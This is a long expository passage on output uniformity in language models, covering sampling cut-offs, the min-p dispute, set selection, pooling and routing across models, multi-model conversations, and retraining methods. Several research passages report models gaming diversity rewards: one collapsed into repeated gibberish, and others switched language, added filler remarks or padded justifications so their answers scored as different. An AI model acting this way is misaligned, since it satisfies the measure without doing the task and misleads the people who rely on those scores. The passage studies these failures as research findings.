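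The researchers took an unfinished answer and listed the model's candidates for the next word in order of probability. The model then completed the text from each candidate, always choosing the most probable continuation. A judging model scored the results, and a candidate counted as valid if its completed text was acceptable. When Qwen3.5-35B was writing a story, invalid words appeared near the top of the list, while valid ones kept turning up far down it, in a search that went to rank 80,000. Because the two groups are mixed, any cut-off strict enough to exclude the invalid words also excludes valid ones.

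The losses compound over a text. If a cut-off keeps 80% of the valid continuations at each of ten choices, about 11% of the valid texts remain reachable (0.8¹⁰). After 20 choices, about 1% remain. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that if valid and invalid words are mixed at many points in a text, any cut-off rule that keeps nearly all output valid loses variety exponentially in this way. Larger models ranked the words only slightly better than smaller ones.

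Weighting is a separate difficulty, because even a model that ranked every valid word above every invalid one would put far too much probability on the top few. Raising the temperature spreads that probability out, but much of it goes to the long tail of invalid words, as in the example with 10,000 nonsensical tokens. Under simplifying assumptions about the shape of the distribution, Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that if temperature is the only control and almost every answer must be valid, variety at least roughly halves at each point where more than one word would do, so ten such points would leave at most about a thousandth of the possible variety.

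The usual cut-offs also fall in the wrong place because each follows a fixed rule. Top-k keeps a fixed number of words, top-p keeps the most likely words up to a fixed share of the probability, and min-p keeps words whose probability is within a fixed ratio of the top word's. But "The capital of France is" has one correct continuation, while "Name a US state" has 50 correct answers. When the software was given the number of valid next words at each step of naming a state, and kept exactly that many from the top of the list, Llama 3.1 8B could produce every state equally often with no errors. The model had ranked the valid words above the invalid ones, so the only problem was the cut-off. The same method was not enough for strings of random digits.

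Banayeeanzade and colleagues then estimated how much variety the ordinary settings miss. They restricted the first two words of each answer to words they had already found to be valid, then let the model continue normally. This produced an embedding-based diversity score of 0.40. Among ordinary settings that kept at least 80% of answers valid, the best scores were 0.33 with top-k, 0.29 with min-p, and 0.25 with either top-p or no cut-off. These averages have spreads of 0.11 to 0.15, so the ranking of the cut-offs is uncertain. The restricted method is impractical because it requires completing and judging a text for every candidate word, but it suggests that the models can give more varied valid answers than these settings produce.

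### The dispute over min-p

Min-p is the most contested of the cut-offs. Nguyen and colleagues introduced it in 2024 in *Turning Up the Heat*, which reported that it produced better and more varied text than other methods, especially at high temperatures. The paper had the 18th highest review score at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) re-examined the paper's data in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* and concluded that the data do not support the claims about min-p.

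The most direct evidence was human ratings of the quality and variety of text written with min-p, top-p and temperature alone, at temperatures of 1, 2 and 3. The original paper left out the scores for temperature alone, a third of the total. It also pooled all the settings into one statistical test, which favoured min-p because one top-p setting was so strict that it lowered top-p's average. Schaeffer and colleagues tested each temperature separately, using only the settings meant to give high diversity. Min-p was significantly better in 5 of 12 comparisons, and in only one after correcting for the number of tests.

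That contradicts the original statement that min-p "consistently" scored higher, but it doesn't show that the methods are equally good. Min-p had the higher average in all 12 comparisons, and chance alone would produce fewer than one significant result in 12. But the comparisons are not independent, since they share raters and min-p scores. The ratings are probably best read as weak evidence that min-p is slightly better.

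Nguyen and colleagues responded by adding the missing scores to their table and running a second study, with new raters, complete stories and less strict top-p settings. Min-p again did better than the alternatives in some high-temperature conditions. But its own quality and variety scores were higher at lower temperatures, where it had no clear lead. So a writer would do better to lower the temperature than to switch to min-p.

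Trying more settings raises a method's best benchmark score, partly through luck. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore tested the same number of settings for every method on a set of school maths problems, which took about 6,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips. Min-p matched the other methods or did slightly worse. Nguyen and colleagues objected to the prompt format, and in a second run with the standard format min-p did better for 2 of 12 models. These tests count correct answers, so they have little bearing on sameness.

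In the original paper, Nguyen and colleagues reported the higher of two win rates for min-p (52.01% instead of 50.14%) and the lower of two for top-p (50.07% instead of 50.43%) on a writing test scored by a model. All four rates are close to a tie. They withdrew a claim that projects using min-p had 1.1 million stars on the code-sharing site GitHub.

### Generating many answers and keeping a few

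Temperature and cut-offs act on one word at a time. Software can instead generate many complete answers, compare them and keep a varied subset. One simple method, K-means clustering, uses the answers' embeddings to sort them into one group for each answer the user wants. The software then keeps the most probable answer from each group.

*A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* compares clustering with a new method, PoolDPP, which scores whole sets of answers. For two answers with qualities q₁ and q₂ and a cosine similarity of c,

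score = q₁ × q₂ × (1 − c²)

The last factor is 0.19 for a similarity of 0.9 and 0.91 for a similarity of 0.3, so at equal quality the less similar pair scores nearly five times as high. Two copies of the same answer score zero. For larger sets, a determinant (a single number calculated from the table of all the similarities) replaces the last factor. The quality of an answer is its probability under the model, raised to the power 1/T. The temperature T now applies to whole answers, and a high value gives more weight to how much the answers differ from one another. The software can draw a set at random in proportion to these scores, or build a high-scoring set greedily, one answer at a time.

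The researchers tested both versions mainly on Gemma 2 9B, keeping ten of 400 continuations for each of 50 web texts. The greedy version gave more varied sets than clustering, with only a small loss of quality, while the random version did worse than clustering over part of the range. However, the measure of variety was nearly the same quantity that the greedy version maximizes. "Quality" meant only the model's own probability for the text, and no people rated the results.

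Another test used ambiguous database requests, where correctness was easier to check. "Show me employees with managers in the NYC office", for example, could mean that the employees are in New York or that their managers are. For each request, the software kept three of 200 queries. PoolDPP balanced correctness and coverage of the different readings better than clustering did. But with one typical setting, only 39% of the greedy version's queries were correct, and they covered 24% of the readings. The main obstacle was the pools themselves, since even the best contained only 42% of the correct readings on average.

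On school maths problems, the greedy version made the solutions much more varied but no more useful. At its most varied setting, at least one of ten solutions was correct for 91.5% of problems, compared with 92.5% at the best ordinary temperature. The share of individual solutions that were correct fell from 68.2% to 50.2%. That drop matters little to a user who can check the answers, but a user who picks a solution at random would be wrong about half the time.

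Generating the pool accounts for nearly all the cost. Keeping ten of 400 answers means paying for 40 times as much text. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* lists a price of $40 per million output tokens, so 400 stories of 500 tokens each would cost about $8, compared with 20 cents for ten. If all 400 are lighthouse stories, selection can't yield any other kind, so it makes sense to vary the prompts while building the pool.

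The random version can select different answers each time it draws from the same pool, an advantage that the variety scores don't measure. When the researchers drew repeatedly from one pool, 20–60% of the selected answers changed from one draw to the next. A service could therefore build one pool for a common request and still give its users different sets, while greedy selection or clustering would give everyone the same ten answers.

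### Which models still allow it

Several leading companies have removed these settings from their newer models. OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-6* tells developers to leave out temperature and top-p unless the model's reasoning is switched off. Developers can switch it off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in the more capable GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. With reasoning on, they also cannot get the word probabilities that PoolDPP needs for its quality scores.

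Anthropic tells developers to omit temperature, top-p and top-k for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and setting them to some values causes an error. According to Anthropic's reference for programmers, no model released after Claude Opus 4.6 supports setting top-p or top-k. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore all three settings, according to a blog post by the software developer Vincent Schmalbach, which cites Google's migration guide. The Chinese company Moonshot fixes temperature and top-p on its hosted Kimi K2.6, according to Kimi's *Model Parameter Reference*.

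OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, warns in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that requests to Claude Sonnet 5 still succeed if they include a temperature, but the model ignores it. A developer could compare five temperatures, get equally repetitive answers at each and wrongly conclude that temperature makes no difference. To check, the developer can send the same open-ended request 20 times at the lowest temperature and 20 times at the highest. If the answers vary equally in both sets, the service may be ignoring the setting.

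People who run an open model themselves have full control over how it picks words. Widely used software for running these models, such as Hugging Face Transformers and vLLM, includes min-p. For a story or a list of ideas, users could start at a temperature of 1 and raise it in small steps until the text starts to lose coherence.

Most people use a chat window, which usually has none of these controls. They can still select a varied subset by hand if they collect 30 ideas using several different prompts, group the similar ones, and keep the best from each group.

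## Drawing on several models

If one model keeps giving the same answers, an obvious next step is to ask several. A program can pool the answers from separate models into one list, and anyone with accounts on a few chatbot services can do the same by hand. Software can also route each question to the model likely to give the most varied answers, or put several models in a conversation where each reads and answers the others' messages. All of these designs rely on the models differing from one another.

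### The limit on pooling

Pooling helps only as far as different models give different answers. Suppose k models each contribute an equal share of a large pool. Let w be the average chance that two answers from the same model match, and b the average chance that answers from two different models match. Two answers drawn at random come from the same model with probability 1/k, so

chance of a match = w/k + b × (1 − 1/k)

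If two answers from the same model match 60% of the time and answers from different models match 10% of the time, two answers drawn at random from a pool of ten such models match 15% of the time. If different models match 50% of the time, the pool's rate is 51%, and adding more models cannot bring it below 50%. In Parikh's census, 95% of the answers named the oak, so two answers drawn at random matched at least 90% of the time, and pooling would have added almost no variety.

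In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) looked for the same problem in real questions to chatbots. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from public chat logs and had 25 models answer each of 100 test requests 50 times. The average cosine similarity between two models' answers to the same request ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. A single model's answers to one request usually averaged above 0.8, so answers from different models were nearly as similar as answers from the same model. Some models produced the same passages word for word. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining models may therefore not produce real variety.

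The similarity scores are hard to interpret without a suitable baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared them with scores for answers to different requests, which are typically 0.1 to 0.2. But two answers to the same request share a topic, a vocabulary and often a format, which raises their similarity even when their ideas differ. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect using answers from 43 of the original study's models. Answers with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 when Claude Fable 5 identified the ideas, and 0.72 when a clustering algorithm grouped the answers.

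Much, but not all, of the apparent sameness therefore comes from answering the same request. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61% of pairs of answers to the same request had similarity scores above 0.8. Among the pairs with different ideas, the share was 20% or 32%, depending on how Schaeffer and colleagues identified the ideas.

Even answers with different ideas have a similarity of about 0.7, so a small drop in similarity can be a useful gain. The formula for matches also works for average similarity. If answers from the same model average 0.80 and answers from different models average 0.77, pooling 25 models lowers the average from 0.80 to about 0.77, which is about a third of the way to 0.7. This is a rough calculation because the figures come from different sets of models and requests.

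Jiang and colleagues also pooled all 1,250 answers to each request, found the 50 that most resembled each other, and counted how many models had written them. If every model had its own distinct answers, all 50 would come from one model. They came from about eight on average, which Jiang and colleagues took as evidence of strong convergence. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated that the 50 would come from about 22 models if the answers did not depend on which model wrote them. Eight is closer to one than to 22, so the models still differed in ways that could make pooled answers more varied.

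For some requests, though, pooling adds little variety. Jiang and colleagues' best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time, for which they found two main clusters of answers, one about a river and one about a weaver. When Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 label 2,150 of the original answers, 90.2% used a river, 4.5% a thief and 3.3% weaving. Two answers drawn at random from that pool would both mention a river about 81% of the time. Fifteen newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI used a river in 80.5% of their answers. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so pooling could add more variety to metaphors about other topics.

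People have also compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study shows whether they do so less often than models do. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a few human answers but excluded them because they suspected that language models had written most of those answers.

### Pooling together with other methods

An early test had already found that pooling models worked much better in combination with other methods. In *Growing a Tail*, Shur-Ofry, Horowitz-Amsalem and colleagues (2024) asked eight models, including GPT-4, Gemini and two early versions of Claude, to name three influential people from the nineteenth century, three good television series and three cities worth visiting. They asked each model each question ten times, which gave about 30 answers per question from each model. For comparison, they took the first ten replies to the same questions posted on one author's X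 account.

Six of the models had an adjustable temperature. The table shows how many different answers those six gave at a temperature of 0.3, and then at a temperature of 1 with the added instruction "Answer from diverse perspectives".

| Question | Ten people | One model, at first | Six models pooled, at first | One model, both changes | Six models pooled, both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
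| People from the nineteenth century | 25 | 4.3 | 10 | 13.3 | 37 |
| Television series | 25 | 5.7 | 17 | 17.5 | 66 |
| Cities | 27 | 5.2 | 14 | 13.6 | 41 |

At first, 180 answers from six models named only ten different people, mostly familiar figures such as Charles Darwin, Karl Marx and Abraham Lincoln. With both changes, the models' pooled answers named more distinct people than the human replies did. Most of that increase came from each model becoming more varied, while the overlap between models shrank only slightly. If no two models had named the same person, the six would have named about 26 people at first and 80 after the changes. The actual pools contained 39% and 46% of those totals.

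The comparison favours the models, because each of their pools had about 180 answers and people gave only 28 to 30. The effective number of kinds, which also reflects how evenly the answers are spread, was higher in the human replies than in the models' pools for named people (about 24 against 18) and cities (26 against 16), but lower for television series (24 against 34). The human figures are probably too low, since 30 answers can never have an effective number above 30. But people on X can see earlier replies and may have avoided repeating them, which would raise the human figures.

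The models gave more names, but sometimes the range of people widened only slightly. Among the six models, the share of women rose from 17% to 30%. In the two models that Shur-Ofry and colleagues could use only through a chat window, asking for diverse perspectives raised the share of non-Western people from zero to 2–3%. The changes did not noticeably increase errors, such as naming someone from the wrong century.

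These models are now obsolete, and several leading companies no longer let developers change the temperature. Schaeffer and colleagues tested 15 newer models, and their results suggest that pooling still works better with a good prompt. They measured the effective rank of the metaphors' embeddings, which is the number of independent directions the embeddings spread over. Telling each model that it was a poet known for startling imagery raised the average effective rank for a single model from 17.4 to 28.9, and the effective rank for all 15 models together from 43.7 to 120.2.

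Some of that difference comes from sample size, because each model wrote only 50 answers per topic, which limits the effective rank to 50. The effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant. The poet prompt may have varied the imagery and wording much more than the underlying comparisons.

### Sending each question to a different model

Liu and colleagues looked for the best model for each request. They had 18 open models from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Gemma families list 50 answers to each of 1,000 requests from real chat users. They scored every list by diversity coverage, which measures both variety and quality.

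No model was best on every request. On about 30% of requests, no model beat all the others by at least 5%, and more than five models each won by that margin on at least 5% of requests. The best single model overall was the smallest OLMo 2, with about 1 billion parameters. On the test requests, it gave 42.6 different answers out of 50, but their average quality was only 3.0 out of 10, resulting in a coverage of 23.8%. Choosing the best model for each request in hindsight raised coverage to 33.0%.

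Choosing a model was still necessary with larger commercial ones. Liu and colleagues also tested five of these, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and none was consistently the best. The models' answers were often better but less varied, so their coverage was only 19–21%.

Liu and colleagues trained a router to choose a model for each request without first generating every model's answers. They used 700 requests for training, 100 for tuning and 200 for the final test. For each training request, they recorded which model's list had the highest coverage. They trained 18 small classifiers, one per model, to predict whether that model's list would have the highest coverage. When a new request arrives, every classifier scores it, and the model with the highest score generates the answers.

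Liu and colleagues tried two ways of turning the request into numbers that a classifier can use. In one, each classifier used its own model's last-layer representation of the request. In the other, all 18 classifiers used the same embedding from a separate model.

| Method | Real user requests | Hand-picked requests |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 23.8% | 38.6% |
| Random choice, weighted by past wins | 21.0% | 39.6% |
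| Router using each model's own representation | 26.3% | 39.3% |
| Router using a shared embedding | 25.7% | 40.7% |
| Best model in hindsight | 33.0% | 59.6% |

On real user requests, the best router closed 27% of the gap between using the best single model throughout and choosing the best model for every request. It picked the best model only 24% of the time, compared with 19.5% for always using the small OLMo model. A router can still do well without picking the best model if the one it picks comes close.

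The hand-picked requests tested whether the routers worked on a different kind of question, since neither had trained on them. Only the router with the shared embedding was significantly better than the best single model. The other did slightly worse than a weighted random choice, which ignores the request. The models' own representations may therefore have helped the classifiers learn patterns specific to the training requests.

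The 33.0% figure for perfect choice probably overstates what any router could achieve. Each model's score depends partly on which 50 answers it happened to produce, so picking the highest of 18 scores favours models whose answers scored well by chance. Choosing the model using one set of answers and scoring it on another would give a fairer ceiling.

Liu and colleagues also combined routing with pooling by taking 25 answers from each of the router's top two models. Coverage rose to 26.7% on user requests and 42.2% on hand-picked ones. Using the same two models for every request, both with good average scores, gave 23.8% and 38.3%, no better than the best single model, so choosing the pair for each request helped here.

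Training the router required 630,000 answers (18 models × 50 answers × 700 requests). Using it takes two to three times as long as always using the small OLMo model, mainly because the router often picks larger models. Its performance also depends on how the user asks for answers. A router trained on requests for long lists scored 14.8% on requests for one answer at a time, below the 18.5% of the best single model.

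Routing can improve the list that one user sees, but it can still leave different users with the same ideas because it sends everyone who asks a given question to the same model. Giving each user a randomly chosen model would spread users across several models' most common answers. Offering human writers a mixture of models relies on the same effect.

### Letting models talk to each other

Conversation could add variety because each model can react to ideas it would not have produced itself. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, tested this in long conversations with no outside information. In the standard setup, three copies of the same model talked without a topic or goal. The prompt told each copy that it existed in an infinite space without rules and could do anything, alone or with the others. The copies spoke in random order, and software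 gave each one the recent messages and older ones from a searchable memory.

Across 73 conditions, Kong and colleagues counted the different words used so far in a conversation and calculated an embedding for every block of ten rounds. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, each held three conversations of 1,000 rounds, while most other tests lasted 200. Within-run semantic diversity is the cosine distance between a block and the first block of the same conversation, and cross-run semantic diversity is the average distance between separate conversations at the same stage.

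The vocabulary kept growing, but the meaning soon stopped moving away from where it began. Over the last 500 rounds, the average distance from the first block was 0.192, with no clear upward trend. This alone cannot prove that a conversation narrowed, because it could cover many subjects and still stay close to its starting point on average. Other measures show some narrowing. In an analysis of word patterns, the effective number of topics in a block fell from 2.4 in the first 100 rounds to 1.6 in the last 100. A version of the Vendi score, scaled to a maximum of 1, fell only from 0.716 to 0.696.

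Human discussions ranged more widely than model conversations. Kong and colleagues compared Reddit threads on six open questions with model conversations that started from the same questions, using 20,000 tokens of each. The average distance from the start was 0.507 for people and 0.367 for models. Reddit threads have many more participants than the three in the model conversations, but adjusting for this only reduced the difference from 0.140 to 0.126.

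### Thirteen attempts to restore variety

Kong and colleagues then tried 13 kinds of change, and none of them reliably restored coherent variety.

| What changed | How | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Five settings from 0 to 2 | Many more words at 2, but much less semantic diversity in some models |
| Length of messages | Up to 1,500 tokens instead of 200 | No reliable gain |
| Word choice | A penalty for continuations that resembled recent messages | More words; within-run diversity fell from 0.144 to 0.110 |
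| Long-term memory | None | More words, less semantic diversity |
| Selection of memories | Memories from more varied times and topics | No reliable gain |
| Prompts and personas | Six alternatives, including rules against repetition, scholars' biographies and brainstorming roles | Gains for some models only |
| Mix of models | GPT-4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Phi-4 together | No reliable gain |
| Safety training | Two community models with fewer refusals | No reliable gain |
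| Tendency to agree | A change to the model's internal activity that cut a measure of this tendency by 58% | No reliable gain |
| Training | Rewards for moving away from earlier messages | Conversations differed more from each other, but consisted of gibberish |
| Number of participants | One, five or ten instead of three | More words with more participants, no consistent semantic gain |
| Conversation software | Two other systems, AutoGen and AgentSociety | Diversity stayed low |
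| Interruptions | An unrelated passage every 30 rounds | Brief shifts, no lasting gain |

Temperature produced the largest gap between variety in vocabulary and variety in meaning. When Kong and colleagues raised it from 0 to 2, Phi-4's vocabulary grew about 36-fold, while its semantic diversity fell from 0.15 to 0.02 within runs and from 0.45 to 0.02 across runs. GPT-4-mini's vocabulary grew about 21-fold, and its within-run diversity fell from 0.11 to 0.03. At a temperature of 2, the models often wrote disconnected fragments in several languages. Long stretches of such text contain many different words, but their embeddings are probably similar. Within a conversation, middle temperatures generally gave the most semantic diversity, so the result is not a reason to avoid a moderate increase.

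Gibberish had the opposite effect on the scores in the training experiment. At each step, the small model Qwen-7B wrote six possible messages and received a higher reward for those whose embeddings were further from those of recent and early messages. The reward did not measure quality, although a penalty discouraged the model from departing too far from its original behaviour. The model ended up repeating a few nonsensical strings, such as variations on "next step" in English and Chinese.

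The repeated strings differed between conversations, so cross-run diversity rose by 0.259, the only statistically significant gain in that measure from any of the 13 changes. Within-run diversity also rose sharply when Kong and colleagues measured it from the first ten rounds, but most of that gain disappeared when they measured from the second ten, because the model had switched to gibberish early and stuck with it. The test covered only one reward formula on one small model, so it can't settle whether retraining can preserve variety, but it does show how easily a model can score well on a measure based on embedding distance.

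The mixed conversations are the most direct test of whether different models keep each other's output varied, but Kong and colleagues tried only one combination, in three conversations. With so few conversations, only large effects are easy to detect. For three conversations with one model, the standard error of cross-run diversity averaged 0.066, so a test could easily miss an increase of 0.1 in diversity. Pooling results from several models makes the tests more sensitive, but correcting for the number of comparisons makes them less so. The mixed test is therefore weak evidence that combining models never helps.

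Kong and colleagues trained a classifier to tell five models apart by their messages and found that each model remained recognizable through long conversations held only with copies of itself. Over 1,000 rounds, the classifier gave the correct model an average probability of 0.97 for GPT-5.6 Terra and 0.99 for Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 0.20 for guessing. The classifier may have relied partly on style, but the result still suggests that someone who wants varied ideas should collect each model's answer before letting the models see each other's work and comment or combine ideas.

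### One-off requests and outside information

Kong and colleagues suspect that the narrowing comes from models repeatedly reading their own output. A single model in conversation with itself for 200 rounds levelled off in a similar way, so the exchange between models is probably not the cause. They studied parts of Llama 3 8B that look up earlier passages and make the same continuation more likely. In 61% of 759 such lookups, the earlier continuation was the model's top prediction for the next word. Each repetition then becomes part of the conversation and can make another more likely. The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from one small model.

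The process has little time to build up in a one-off request. If someone asks five models for a story each, the answers depend only on the request, not on hundreds of earlier messages. The answers may still be alike, but that would be due to the same factors that limit pooling. Short conversations can even add variety, for example when a user asks for five more ideas and the model avoids the ones it has already listed. The models in those tests had a clear task and only a few earlier answers to avoid, whereas Kong and colleagues' rules against repetition had to work for 200 rounds without a topic.

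The results also do not extend to systems that search the web, run experiments or receive comments from people. The unrelated passages were the only outside material that Kong and colleagues added during a conversation. Their effect soon faded, which is unsurprising because they were irrelevant to the discussion and the software did not store them in memory. Useful new information would be relevant to the task and remain available in later rounds. Kong and colleagues recommend renewing such systems with new data and perspectives but did not test whether this prevents the narrowing. The information would probably also have to differ between agents, since ten agents that read the same top search result could still end up with the same idea.

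## Retraining the model to keep its variety

Prompts, sampling settings and combinations of models all work with the distribution produced by training. Retraining changes that distribution, but it is mainly an option for developers and people who run open models.

### Where the variety is lost

Post-training usually has three stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. In preference optimization, it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and software reinforces the ones that score well. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured variety after each stage in OLMo 3 7B, whose intermediate versions and training data are public. They collected 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including stories, summaries, maths and disputed questions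 of value, and calculated the average distance between the embeddings of each pair of answers.

Two versions of the model went through the same three stages with different data. The Think version was trained first on about 2.3 million worked solutions from just two other models. The Instruct version started from Think's weights after that first stage and was trained on another 2.2 million answers from more sources. The RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

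| Version | Example answers | Preference pairs | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

Think lost nearly all its variety in the first stage, so training on preference pairs could remove little more. Instruct's broader training examples brought variety back up from 38% to 62%, but the preference stage then removed most of that gain. In the Tulu-70B test of verbalized sampling, the largest loss also occurred in the first stage.

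Skipping the first two stages is not a good solution. RL-Zero models solved 50–61% of school maths problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think. Their stories were as varied as the base model's, but a judging model rated them no better in quality. It rated Think's and Instruct's stories above the base model's more than 97% of the time.

Some of the lost variety was worthless because it consisted of wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues repeated the comparison using only correct answers on six tasks that software could check. On a test of following exact instructions, 83% of the drop in variety remained. The share was 57–64% for maths, 38% for one set of programming problems and under 10% for another. Developers who want to restore variety should therefore measure it only among acceptable answers, because the training may otherwise bring back errors.

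The results suggest drawing example answers from many different models or people. But Think and Instruct ended up about equally uniform, so better examples may not help much if the preference stage that follows stays the same. This evidence comes from one model family at one size, and the two sets of examples differed in more than the number of sources. Karouzos and colleagues also conclude that changes made when the model is used cannot solve the problem alone. Their main evidence is that switching off Think's written reasoning did not restore variety, which is weak evidence about prompts that ask for several answers.

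More post-training data can reduce variety further if the data are narrow. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), Springer, Advani and colleagues had models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families write stories, and used a judging model to label eight features of each story, including its location, genre and main character's name. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but larger post-trained models wrote less varied ones. When the researchers trained models themselves, variety fell as the number of examples grew and as the model fitted them more closely. A large model can probably imitate a narrow set of examples more exactly than a small one can.

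Even fully restoring the base model's variety might not be enough for fiction. According to *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026), base models already choose more predictable words than professional writers do. For Gemma 3 4B, the writers' uncertainty was 2.21 times the model's before instruction training and 3.90 times after it. One response is to train the base model further on a varied collection of creative writing before applying reinforcement learning, as in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*.

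### Choosing rare but good examples

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common way to train on pairs of answers. For each pair, it minimizes

loss = −log σ(β × [gain of the preferred answer − gain of the rejected answer])

An answer's gain is the logarithm of the ratio between its current probability and its probability under the starting model. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model can move from where it started. The loss falls when the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. When software creates the pairs, it usually takes the highest-scoring answer as preferred and the lowest-scoring as rejected, so a good but unusual answer that comes second has no effect on training.

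*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps this formula and changes only the choice of pairs. The model writes many answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them. The software picks the most unusual of the high-scoring answers as preferred and the least unusual of the low-scoring ones as rejected. A setting called ρ determines which scores count as high or low. If scores run from 2 to 12 and ρ is 30%, an answer can be preferred only if it scores 9 or more, and rejected only if it scores 5 or less. An answer can count as unusual because the model gives it a low probability, because it contains rare words, or because a judging model rates it the most different.

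Researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to invent people, each with a first name, a birthplace and a job. Before this training, the model named more than 10% of the people Astrid. The researchers generated 10,000 people from each version and divided the number of different names, cities and jobs by the number of valid answers. The average was 24% for the original model, 9% after ordinary DPO and 54% with the new method, when training used fresh answers throughout. Quality scores hardly changed. But training and testing used the same single prompt, so the result shows only that a model can learn to vary its answers to a prompt it was trained on.

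The story results are more modest than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract reports a 74.6% increase in story diversity over DPO, but this figure counts the different words in lists of five keywords for a story title, not in the stories themselves. The keyword lists scored 6.4% lower for quality. When the original Llama model wrote full paragraphs from those keywords, each set of 16 stories contained 15% more different words than with DPO's keywords and 6% more than with the original model's own. The paragraphs' quality score was about 2% lower than with DPO. Stories that use different words can still share a plot. The comparisons included higher temperatures but not prompts that ask for variety.

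Choosing one pair of answers discards most of the others. *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) uses all the pairs but multiplies each pair's loss by the preferred answer's deviation, which is its average distance from the other answers to the same prompt. Suppose two good stories are 0.1 apart and a third is 0.7 from both. The first two have deviations of 0.4 and the third has 0.7, so pairs in which the third is the preferred answer count 1.75 times as much. The method needs at least three answers per prompt because two answers would always have the same deviation.

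Chung and colleagues took their data from a Reddit forum where many people write stories for the same prompt and readers vote on them. Stories from the best 8-billion-parameter model were about as varied as the human ones and similar in quality to GPT-4o's. People also compared the new method with ordinary DPO and GPT-4o, and the results supported the automatic scores. Quality fell when there were too few stories per prompt, but using only high-quality stories or slightly changing the formula fixed this. A developer who trains on one model's answers would not have the variety that Reddit users supplied.

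### Rewarding answers that differ

In reinforcement learning, the usual approach is to have the model write a group of answers to one prompt and subtract the group's average reward from each answer's reward. Answers with a positive result become more likely and the rest less likely. DARLING, which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, instead uses

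reward = quality × share of the other answers that differ in meaning

Suppose a model writes four jokes about cars. Three use the same pun about a fork in the road and each score 0.8 for quality. The fourth is about a Lamb-orghini and scores 0.7.

| Joke | Quality | Quality minus average | Share that differ | Quality × share | New reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each fork joke | 0.800 | +0.025 | 1/3 | 0.267 | −0.108 |
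| Lamb-orghini joke | 0.700 | −0.075 | 1 | 0.700 | +0.325 |

Rewarding quality alone would make the fork jokes more likely, whereas the new reward strongly reinforces the other joke. If the fourth answer were gibberish with a quality of 0.2, its reward of 0.2 would still be below the fork jokes' 0.267. Adding the two scores instead of multiplying them would give the gibberish 1.2 and the fork jokes 1.13, so training would reinforce the gibberish. In practice, adding worked nearly as well once Li and colleagues had put the scores on a common scale. Multiplying also has a weakness. In this example, any different joke with a quality above 0.267, a third of the fork jokes' quality, would get a higher reward than they do.

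The researchers trained two Llama models on 10,000 requests from real chat users. A classifier identified which answers differed in meaning. The table shows the number of different kinds of answer on NoveltyBench and the win rate on AlpacaEval, which uses a model as judge.

| Training | 8B model, kinds | 8B model, win rate | 70B model, kinds | 70B model, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released version | 5.28 | 31.9% | 2.95 | 44.6% |
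| Quality reward only | 2.08 | 48.7% | 2.31 | 73.3% |
| Diverse Preference Optimization | 4.34 | 43.5% | no data | no data |
| DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% | 4.26 | 80.4% |

DARLING mostly prevented the 8B model from losing variety while its quality improved, and it increased the number of kinds of response from the 70B model by 44%. Part of the quality advantage came from an unrelated change to how the software scales rewards. With training on quality alone, that change raised the 8B model's win rate from 48.7% to 52.6%. Adding the diversity term raised it to 55.2%, so the term accounts for less than half of the total gain.

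The classifier was trained on the same human-labelled pairs as NoveltyBench's own, so the test closely resembles what the training rewarded. The maths results are a more independent check because they depend only on correct answers. On four sets of competition problems, Qwen3-4B solved 26.9% on one attempt when trained with DARLING, compared with 23.4% when trained for correctness alone. With 128 attempts at each problem, it solved 61.0% at least once, compared with 53.4%. Exploring different approaches during training apparently helped the model find better ones.

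With a cruder diversity score, the model could earn reward without giving different answers. When Li and colleagues rewarded four-word sequences that appeared in no other answer, the 8B Llama model produced only 3.59 kinds of answer on NoveltyBench. In maths, the model often switched to another language or added remarks about how hard the problem was, which made the wording unique without adding a new solution. Its accuracy on one attempt was slightly lower than with training for correctness alone.

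Even the semantic version can reward padding. When a user asked for one online shop for a leather wallet and said they didn't need an explanation, the original 70B model answered "Amazon" four times. The retrained model suggested Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, but added a long justification each time.

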